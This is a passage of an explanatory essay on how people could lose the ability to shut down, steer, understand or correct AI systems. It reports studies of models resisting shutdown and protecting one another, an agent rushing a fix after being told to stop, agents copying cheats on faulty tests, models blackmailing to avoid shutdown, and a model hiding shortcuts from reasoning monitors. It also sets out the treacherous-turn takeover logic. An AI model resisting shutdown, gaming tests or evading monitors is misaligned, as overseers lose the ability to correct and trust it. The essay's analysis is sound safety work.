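Much of what looks like resistance therefore seems to be reasonable doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests it could not check and none of those it could. But doubt doesn't explain every failure, because in the recordings of real developers at work, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to stop, and took it as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out".

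These rates are much lower than Palisade's, though the tests are too different to show how much models have improved. Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model did once a request had arrived, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would get a perfect score. The models in these tests were also pursuing goals that people had given them, and a model might resist harder for a goal it had picked up in training.

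Companies may increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. A company could not rely on such a model to switch off another one. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

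### Copies that nobody has the authority to stop

In most of today's deployments, the operator can stop a model even if it refuses to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model that separates an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. Shutdown counts only if any subagents have also stopped, so an agent could obey perfectly and still leave part of the system running.

Suppose a company switches off an agent in its own data centre and then learns that copies are running on rented servers in three other countries. The company has to ask the firms that own the servers to shut the copies down, and if they refuse, it needs a court or a foreign government to act. This could happen even if the copies don't resist being shut down, since a thief or a careless employee could have made them.

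The company has then lost the ability to shut down its system. On the binary view, this counts as loss of control only if nobody else can stop the copies either, for instance because nobody knows where they are.

An AI system is harder to shut down when there are many copies of it. Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of finding any given copy, and finding one doesn't help them find the others. If there are 20 copies, their chance of finding them all is about 36%, and one remaining copy could be enough to start again.

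### When stopping costs too much

Even a cooperative system can be hard to stop safely. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is partway through constructing a building when someone tells it to shut down. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has started, part of the agent may have to keep running for days. They conclude that even defining "shut down" is difficult for a system with many activities in the world.

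The cost of shutting down an AI system grows as people come to depend on it. For example, an AI system might be balancing a country's electricity supply when engineers find signs of a fault that could cause $50 billion of damage. If changing to manual control would cost $2 billion, they should do so when they think the chance of disaster is above 4%. Ten years later, the AI system and its off switch are the same, but the manual control rooms have closed and few people know how to run the grid by hand, so the change would cost $20 billion. The engineers should now act only if the chance is above 40%, so a 10% chance, which would have justified a shutdown before, no longer does.

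These engineers could stop the system, and they sensibly keep it running because it is worth more to them that way. But their options are much worse than they were ten years earlier, and they may never have decided to make them worse. As with the hypothetical benefits ministry, whether they have full control depends on whether people could still tolerate taking the task back.

Unlike resistance, this problem has fairly ordinary remedies. The company could keep one control room open, practise manual operation every year and design the system so that engineers can stop one region at a time. If these precautions kept the cost of a shutdown at $5 billion, the company could act on a 10% chance. But it would have to pay for them every year, and in most years it would see no benefit.

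### Stopped but not corrected

Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that programmers who found a bug in a contemporary AI system could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". Programmers can still stop most systems, but modifying one to remove a particular fault is harder. Stopping a system only delays the problem if they restart it with the fault still there.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how cheating by AI agents can persist after an attempt to correct it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty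 test, which the instructions forbade.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the code accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching and rejecting cheats, the natural correction, only partly stopped other agents from copying them. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) also cheated. That is far below the rate for accepted cheats but still several times the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

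A likely reason is that other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. The reviewer corrected that one piece of work but left the method in the record, where everyone could read it.

Corrections worked better when honest agents posted warnings that named the faulty test and the rule. The number of cheats fell from 61 out of 80 with no warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But if the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

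Handing the work to a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These results come from one kind of task with one kind of flaw, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show that cheating among agents is uncorrectable. But the models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, stayed the same throughout. The cheating spread through what the agents read. A company that retrained or replaced its model but kept the old shared record might therefore see the cheating return. Switching the agents off overnight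 would also leave the record in place.

### Published weights

A developer can also give up the ability to correct a model by publishing its weights, even if the model never misbehaves. When a developer runs a model only on its own servers, it can replace a faulty version for every user at once. Once the weights are published, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can release a better version later, but it can't make people delete the old one.

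Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest failure rate in Biyani and colleagues' Terminal-Bench tests, is a model of this kind. If its developer trained a new version that always stopped when a verified operator asked, people who installed it would benefit, but everyone else could keep running the old one, either because they preferred it or had never heard of the problem.

Publishing a model's weights also has advantages for control. Anyone with a copy can retrain it without waiting for the developer, and researchers can study its internals. Vaid, for example, used the published model Llama-3.1-8B to test whether an accepted cheat registered internally as permission to cheat, and found some evidence that it did. But after publication, no one can correct every copy of the model.

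On the binary view, this isn't loss of control, because each copy still has an operator who can switch it off. On the graded view, it is a partial loss, and a permanent one for that version of the model. How much it matters depends on what the model can do. An old version that writes clumsy emails will do little harm, but a serious fault in a much more capable model could do much more. The developer could only warn the people who held copies, and it wouldn't have a complete list of them.

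## Losing the ability to steer or understand an AI system

An AI system that its operators can switch off and repair may still not do what they want. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and pulls in at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

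*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) treats implicit and aligned control as layers added to literal obedience. Implicit control adds common sense, and aligned control adds inferences about what the person meant. Both layers can prevent accidents when people give careless orders, but they also leave a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop less sure where it will stop.

Yampolskiy sees a trade-off between safety and control. As Uuk and colleagues restate it, a system that takes every order literally is unsafe, and one that decides everything for itself no longer follows orders. Between these extremes, developers can make a system safer by giving it more freedom to interpret requests, but this makes it harder to predict and therefore harder to control. Yampolskiy also argues that full control is impossible. Even literal obedience has a logical limit, since no system can completely obey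 the order "Disobey me."

Whether this is a trade depends on what control means. If it means that the driver follows the passenger's words, any interpretation reduces it. But Chin and colleagues define control as reliably reaching one's goals. By that definition, a passenger whose driver understands what she wants has more control over her journey than one whose driver takes her literally and brakes on the highway. She loses control when the driver guesses wrong, for example by continuing to the next rest stop when she smells smoke and wants to stop immediately. So how much control developers give up depends on how often the system interprets people correctly, which depends on how well developers can train it.

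### How far training steers a model

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

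The obvious first method, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, barely helped. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The most efficient training used examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
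|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

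The models in the last two rows have the same score, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on close copies of a test can improve the score on that test without changing much else. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training. It almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

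The researchers think the original problem arose because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests the model was using tools to act on its own. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

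It is still hard to predict how far the effects of training will spread. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. It is just as hard to predict how bad behaviour will spread, as two experiments contrasted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* show. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task.

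In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over well and some didn't, but developers had to run the experiments to find out which training did.

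The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more hopeful, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately". That would help with aligned control, since a car needs some understanding of people to infer what its passenger wants. But it isn't enough, since Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on a vast amount of human text and still misbehaved in 22% of Kutasov and colleagues' tests.

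Steering seems to be improving. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Gray Swan warns that even small rates add up, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. With 50 independent chances in a day, an agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent with a 4.1% rate would have an 88% chance. On the graded view, the operators of both agents have lost some control, the second more than the first. On the binary view, neither has lost control, because both operators can still stop their agents.

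### Predicting, explaining and judging

These rates include only the cheating that somebody noticed. People have to understand a system to know how well they are steering it. Understanding it can mean predicting what it will do, explaining why it did something, or judging whether its work is right.

Suppose a railway company uses an AI system to write its timetable. The staff may be able to predict that the system will give the busiest lines the most trains, but be unable to explain why it cancelled the 7:40 train last Tuesday. An investigator might explain that cancellation afterwards without being able to predict the next one. Someone who can do neither can still judge part of the system's work by checking that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. Judging whether the timetable is the best one for passengers is much harder.

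The company would need prediction to decide whether to let the system run unsupervised, and explanation to repair it after a fault. Judgement may be enough if the work is easy to check and mistakes do no harm before someone checks it.

The most convenient evidence for all three is the reasoning that many models write out before answering, often called a chain of thought. Researchers can search it for signs of deception or cheating. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that this reasoning may leave out what led to the answer.

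Training can accidentally make an AI system harder to understand. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

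To see how misleading this could be, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts then rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. A person reading the reasoning would find about 89 of the first 100 shortcuts, but only about 80 of the 126 at the end. The shortcuts visible to the reader would have fallen by about a tenth while the actual total rose by about a quarter, and those missing from the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46.

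This was a small run, and Google didn't use it to make any product. Still, the cause seems fairly clear, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalties. Google tries to avoid the problem by not training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and it urges other companies to keep reasoning readable too, according to another passage of the report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

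Even without such accidents, the reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also differ in how well they control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist.

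According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitors of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. At least for now, this kind of monitoring may therefore work better against misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought than against simple cheating.

### Using what nobody understands

People safely use many things they don't understand. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that steam engines worked for a long time before anyone knew why, and that the effort to explain them produced thermodynamics. People had taken aspirin for more than seventy years, and doctors could predict that it would relieve pain, before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it does so.

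People also often rely on someone else's understanding. Few airline passengers could explain how a wing works, but they can trust engineers who understand it. Managers can't read employees' minds, yet most companies function well enough by checking people's work and giving them more responsibility as they earn it.

People can sometimes control an AI system they can't explain. Being able to predict what it will do and judge the results is often enough. This is probably true for many of today's uses of AI, because the work is routine and a person can undo a mistake.

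The comparison with engines and drugs is limited because an AI model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Engineers could learn how much pressure a boiler could take by testing boilers, since a boiler bursts at the same pressure whether or not anyone is testing it. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it is being tested, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. Employees can also behave better when they know someone is watching, but a company can give thousands of copies of one AI model access to its systems on the same day.

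If a model can detect when it is being tested, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence about what it will do next. It would help to know why the model behaved well, for example because it is generally disposed to be honest or because it detected the test. Predicting its behaviour then depends partly on explaining it, whereas doctors could predict aspirin's effects before anyone knew how the drug worked.

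### Reading the inside of a network

Researchers may be able to find such explanations by looking inside a model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now spends much of its time on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. A language model is a neural network made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron calculates a number from its inputs and passes it on, and it "fires" when the inputs contain something it has learned to respond to.

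For years, researchers thought most neurons in neural networks were too confusing to interpret. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same one, so people have to separate the concepts across the whole network before they can interpret any part of it.

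In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped to establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly mistaken. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons have one main job, from which related jobs branch off. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat and car neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline, so it also fires for foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

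Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. An earlier project of Cammarata's interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in another model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now puts the figure for that model at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

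These numbers don't show that understanding has improved fiftyfold. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and Cammarata concedes that the exact share depends on what one counts as a single job. But other research also suggests that understanding has improved. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, found that researchers could describe neurons concisely and predict when they would fire.

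Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar result at Anthropic with a different method. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated ideas at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related ideas, so researchers could still interpret them.

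Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

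The objection is strong if people want proof that a model contains nothing dangerous. In a network with a million neurons, 2% is 20,000, and a harmful plan might involve only a few of them, or only ones that look innocent individually. The objection is weaker if people want to explain something that has already happened. To learn whether an agent deleted a database by mistake, an investigator only has to find the neurons that influenced that decision. Readable neurons are therefore likely to help with explanation sooner than with prediction. They may not help much with judging whether a model's work is right, since someone who knew exactly how a model had planned a bridge would still have to check that the bridge could carry its load.

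### Losing one ability and keeping the others

People can lose any one of the four abilities and keep the other three, at least for a time. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Ability lost | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | An AI system balances a country's power supply, and the manual control rooms have closed | Engineers can direct the system, follow its decisions and update it while it runs |
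| Steering | A coding agent keeps finding new ways to cheat on its tests | Developers can see each cheat and what caused it, stop the agent and train that cheat out |
| Understanding | A bank's lending system meets all its targets, but nobody can tell why it refuses particular people | The bank can change the targets, retrain the system or switch it off |
| Correcting | A chatbot sometimes invents refund rules, and the only company able to retrain it has closed | Staff know about the fault, can direct the chatbot's other work and can switch it off |

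People have lost some control in every row, according to the graded definition. None of these cases meets the binary definition, except perhaps the first, if nobody could ever accept the consequences of a shutdown.

In the third row, unlike the others, people may not know what else they have lost. The bank can change the system's targets, but if the system meets the new ones by refusing anyone who might complain, the bank is no longer steering it. The bank can also retrain the system, but it can't tell whether the retraining has removed a fault or only taught the system to pass the test for it. In the other rows, people can see what they have lost. The engineers know that they have no control rooms, and the developers can count the cheats.

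Google's training run is a real, small-scale case of this. The model was becoming harder to steer, but the most convenient evidence made it look easier to steer. Developers could similarly misjudge whether they have corrected a model. If Anthropic had judged its training only by the blackmail test, it could have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's problem was solved. A company can also wrongly believe it has shut down a model if it doesn't know about every copy.

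People can notice some failures, such as a missing database or a power outage, without understanding how the AI system works internally. They can also test some of their abilities to control it without that understanding, for instance by switching it off every month and checking the power meter. Understanding matters most for failures that do no immediate visible damage, and for systems that might behave differently in a test.

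This is a reason to worry about definitions that leave out understanding, such as those from the EU's Code and the UN panel. A company could honestly report that it had every ability these definitions list and be wrong about all of them.

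## Whether control fails suddenly or by degrees

A company may lose control of its AI systems slowly, still believe it has control, and then discover the loss all at once. People who argue about whether control fails suddenly or by degrees often treat three questions as one: whether people's ability to control AI systems declines smoothly, whether the visible failure comes all at once, and whether people can undo the loss.

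A failure can build slowly or quickly, happen suddenly or gradually, and be reversible or permanent, in almost any combination. A steel bridge can rust for thirty years, collapse in an afternoon, and then be replaced. A language can lose its speakers over a century with no single decisive moment, yet nobody can fully revive it after the last speaker dies. A power cut is sudden but usually ends within hours.

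A binary definition of loss of control concerns only whether the loss can be undone. Under the 2026 definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, people could lose control in an hour or over fifty years, as long as regaining it was impossible or extremely costly. Someone who uses a graded definition can still expect control to fall from high to low within a week.

IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues about their colour-coded scale, borrows Hemingway's line about how people go bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." On this account, the ability to control AI declines gradually and the visible failure comes suddenly. Verma, one of the three interviewees, adds that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

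### Systems that wait

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a sudden failure, which he called the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals. While it is weak, it cooperates, because the developers would retrain it or switch it off if it acted on its own goals. It gets better at cooperating as it becomes more capable, then stops cooperating once it is strong enough to defeat them.

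A system like this could change its behaviour abruptly even if its strength grew steadily. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It does better by cooperating as long as its chance of success is below 40%. That chance could climb from 5% to 39% over two years while the developers saw only good work, and at 41% the system would attempt a takeover.

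Bostrom pointed out that a treacherous turn doesn't require a hidden plan. An AI system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might do helpful work for years because that is the best method it has, then become clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Anyone who had checked its intentions before then would have found no deceit.

He also feared that early experience with AI would mislead people. If early systems cause accidents because they are stupid, and smarter ones cause fewer, companies will reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer. They would be right until a system was smart enough to behave well while it waited for a chance to take control.

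Some AI systems can already recognise a test and cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. A treacherous turn would need both skills, but having them does not show that a system is waiting to turn against its developers. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) and *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) report that Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed both skills in lectures in November 2026.

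### Progress that speeds itself up

Control could also fail suddenly if AI systems improve too fast for anyone to keep up. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".

Suppose, for illustration, that the capability of AI systems doubles in 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Capability then grows 32-fold in the first year and another 32-fold in the next four months, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, the same growth would take three years. The doubling times never add up to more than 18 months, however many doublings there are, so something, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to slow the process before then.

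AI has begun to speed up AI research in at least one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still ran the work. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

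Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano thinks something similar is possible. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as thinking it quite likely that in a rapid intelligence explosion people would "at some point during that process" become unable to control the systems they were producing. He doubts that today's risk assessments would detect this in time. So even if control were lost quickly, people might not be able to say when it happened.

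Cotra's "if" matters because progress can become twice as fast without continuing to accelerate. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then had no further effect, each doubling of capability would take half as long as before, but that time would not keep shrinking. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the assessment "is missing too much". The speed-up looks fairly secure, since even the bottom of METR's range is well above 1, but it is still unclear whether it compounds.

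### Small failures and partial warnings

One argument for expecting a gradual failure is that waiting for the right moment to make a treacherous turn takes good judgement. A system has to know its own strength and its developers' defences, and less capable systems should be bad at estimating both. If 10,000 agents were waiting and one in a thousand acted too early, people would see ten failed attempts and learn of the danger before a stronger system tried.

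Researchers can already learn from many smaller failures. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) cites an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that has documented hundreds of real incidents, using conversations with AI systems that users had posted publicly.

Bollinger and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which staff check a useful AI agent's work less and less. It resembles gradual disempowerment on the scale of a single office, and it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have. To detect it, someone would have to watch how the staff respond to the agent as well as what the agent does.

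Institutions can also adapt when they see warnings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it grew faster after the July breach. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Amodei responded to the year's hacking incidents by calling for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

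But a warning helps only if people recognise it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold in advance, yet even reviewers with unusually deep access could not be sure whether the models had crossed it. Recognising a warning is harder with only public information. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that people can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone.

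### When the response takes longer than the harm

A smooth decline and a sudden failure can be parts of the same event. People can control a harmful action only if they can stop it before it does irreversible harm:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to irreversible harm

Detection time runs from the start of the action until somebody notices it. Decision time is how long people then take to choose a response. Stopping time is how long they take to carry it out. Eurasia Review also counts the time needed to confirm that the response worked.

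The numbers in this example are invented. A company stores records for hospitals and lets its AI agents delete old files. If an agent started deleting everything by mistake, nobody could recover the records after it reached the last backup. On day 0, the agent would take 120 minutes to reach the last backup. The company keeps giving its agents faster tools, so this time halves every 180 days.

The company's response changes more slowly. As the logs grow, detection takes 1.2 seconds longer each day. Managers who rarely face an alarm get out of practice, so decisions also take 1.2 seconds longer each day. Engineers improve the off switch, which shortens the stopping time by 0.6 seconds each day. All times in the table are in minutes unless marked otherwise.

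| Day | Detect | Decide | Stop | Total response | Time to irreversible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 120.0 | 75 minutes to spare |
| 100 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 48.0 | 81.6 | 34 minutes to spare |
| 219 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 4 seconds to spare |
| 220 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 10 seconds too late |
| 360 | 27.2 | 22.2 | 6.4 | 55.8 | 30.0 | 26 minutes too late |

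From day 220 on, the company can no longer save the records if an agent starts deleting them. Nobody changes a setting that day, and no alarm sounds. The company might discover the loss of control on day 300, when an agent starts deleting records, or it might never find out.

Until an agent wipes the last backup, the company can still undo its loss of control. For example, it could make agents wait an hour before deleting any backup. On day 360, this would raise the time to irreversible harm from 30 minutes to 90, well above the 56 minutes the company needs. Once the last backup is gone, the company could still impose the delay, but it could not recover the records.

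The change is this sharp only because the example gives every response an exact length, whereas real response times vary. If the company's total response time varied around the figures in the table with a standard deviation of ten minutes, its chance of stopping a deletion in time would be above 99.9% on day 100, 83% on day 180, about 50% on day 220 and 19% on day 260. So although any single deletion is either stopped in time or not, the company's control over all the deletions that might happen is a matter of degree. Eurasia Review rightly warns against judging by average response times. On day 180 the company's average response is nearly ten minutes faster than it needs to be, yet about one response in six would still be too late.

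Stix and colleagues describe a similar pattern for society. They expect AI systems to acquire more access, permissions and capability until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems could cause loss of control if something triggered it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so even solving alignment perfectly would not remove the danger. In the example, the company is in such a state from day 220, and the agent's mistake is the trigger.

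They think people who reach this state would have to hold it in "perennial suspension", which means preventing a trigger indefinitely. That would be hard to do, since even a 2% chance of a trigger each year would mean a 64% chance of at least one over fifty years. The storage company has a better option. It can leave the state of vulnerability by restoring its margin of time. Societies could do the same for many uses of AI if they were willing to make some things slower. Where machines act within seconds, people don't have time to decide, so they have to set limits beforehand that the AI system can't change.

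### How fast task lengths are growing

METR has measured one quantity that affects this timing, a model's 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes in March 2025, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026).

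Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 59 minutes. In 2025 METR projected that models would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, they would get there around September 2027. At that pace, if a government took two years to pass and enforce a law, horizons would grow about a hundredfold before it took effect.

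Longer tasks mainly increase detection time. Suppose a supervisor reads an agent's work only when it is finished, and the agent works five times as fast as a person. The agent finishes a task that would take a person one hour in 12 minutes, so a mistake at the start goes unnoticed for 12 minutes at most. A task that would take a person 27 hours takes the agent more than five, and an early mistake can go unnoticed for that long. To keep detection time from growing, the company has to monitor the agent while it works.

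Task length differs from time to harm, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system spends on it or how long it can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time to harm also depends on what an agent can reach. An agent with a horizon of a few minutes could wipe a database in seconds if it had the password, which an agent with a horizon of 27 hours could not do without access. Longer horizons let agents carry out more complicated kinds of harm, but some of these would give defenders more time, since an attack that takes an agent five hours is easier to interrupt than one that takes 12 minutes.

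The measurements may also overstate what AI systems can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam criticises forecasts based on them, arguing that real work is much messier than METR's self-contained software tasks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. In October OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore far below the benchmark figure of 27 hours. Naam is right that this figure is a poor guide to what agents can do unsupervised in a real company. But the success rates were only 23% and 13% in March, so agents are improving quickly at messy work too.

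### What would tell them apart

Even if both sides accept that a smooth decline can end in a sudden failure, they disagree about how much warning people will get. They make different predictions about several things people could observe before a disaster.

| What people could observe | If the failure is sudden | If the failure is gradual |
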